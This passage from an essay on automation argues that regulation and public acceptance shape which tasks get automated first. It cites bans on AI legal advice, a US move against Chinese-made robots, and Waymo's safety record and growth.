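On this view, the order of automation can differ from the order in which machines become capable. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, which hold back a digital task, and resistance to self-driving cars despite the cars' safety record. A warehouse owner, by contrast, can often install a robot without asking customers to trust it. Rules can also affect the supply of machines. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* (2026) reports that the United States moved in July to ban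 future sales of Chinese-made robots, though many of the robots that might run Google's software come from China.

Waymo's record supports part of this argument. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but its data still covered only five metropolitan areas, so technical performance there hadn't led to general use. However, its mileage more than doubled in nine months, which shows that a company can expand quickly where regulators and customers accept the service. For taxis in those cities, organisations and rules were by then causing less delay than many forecasters assume. The formula for t has no term for this delay, which may be much longer in a hospital or a court.
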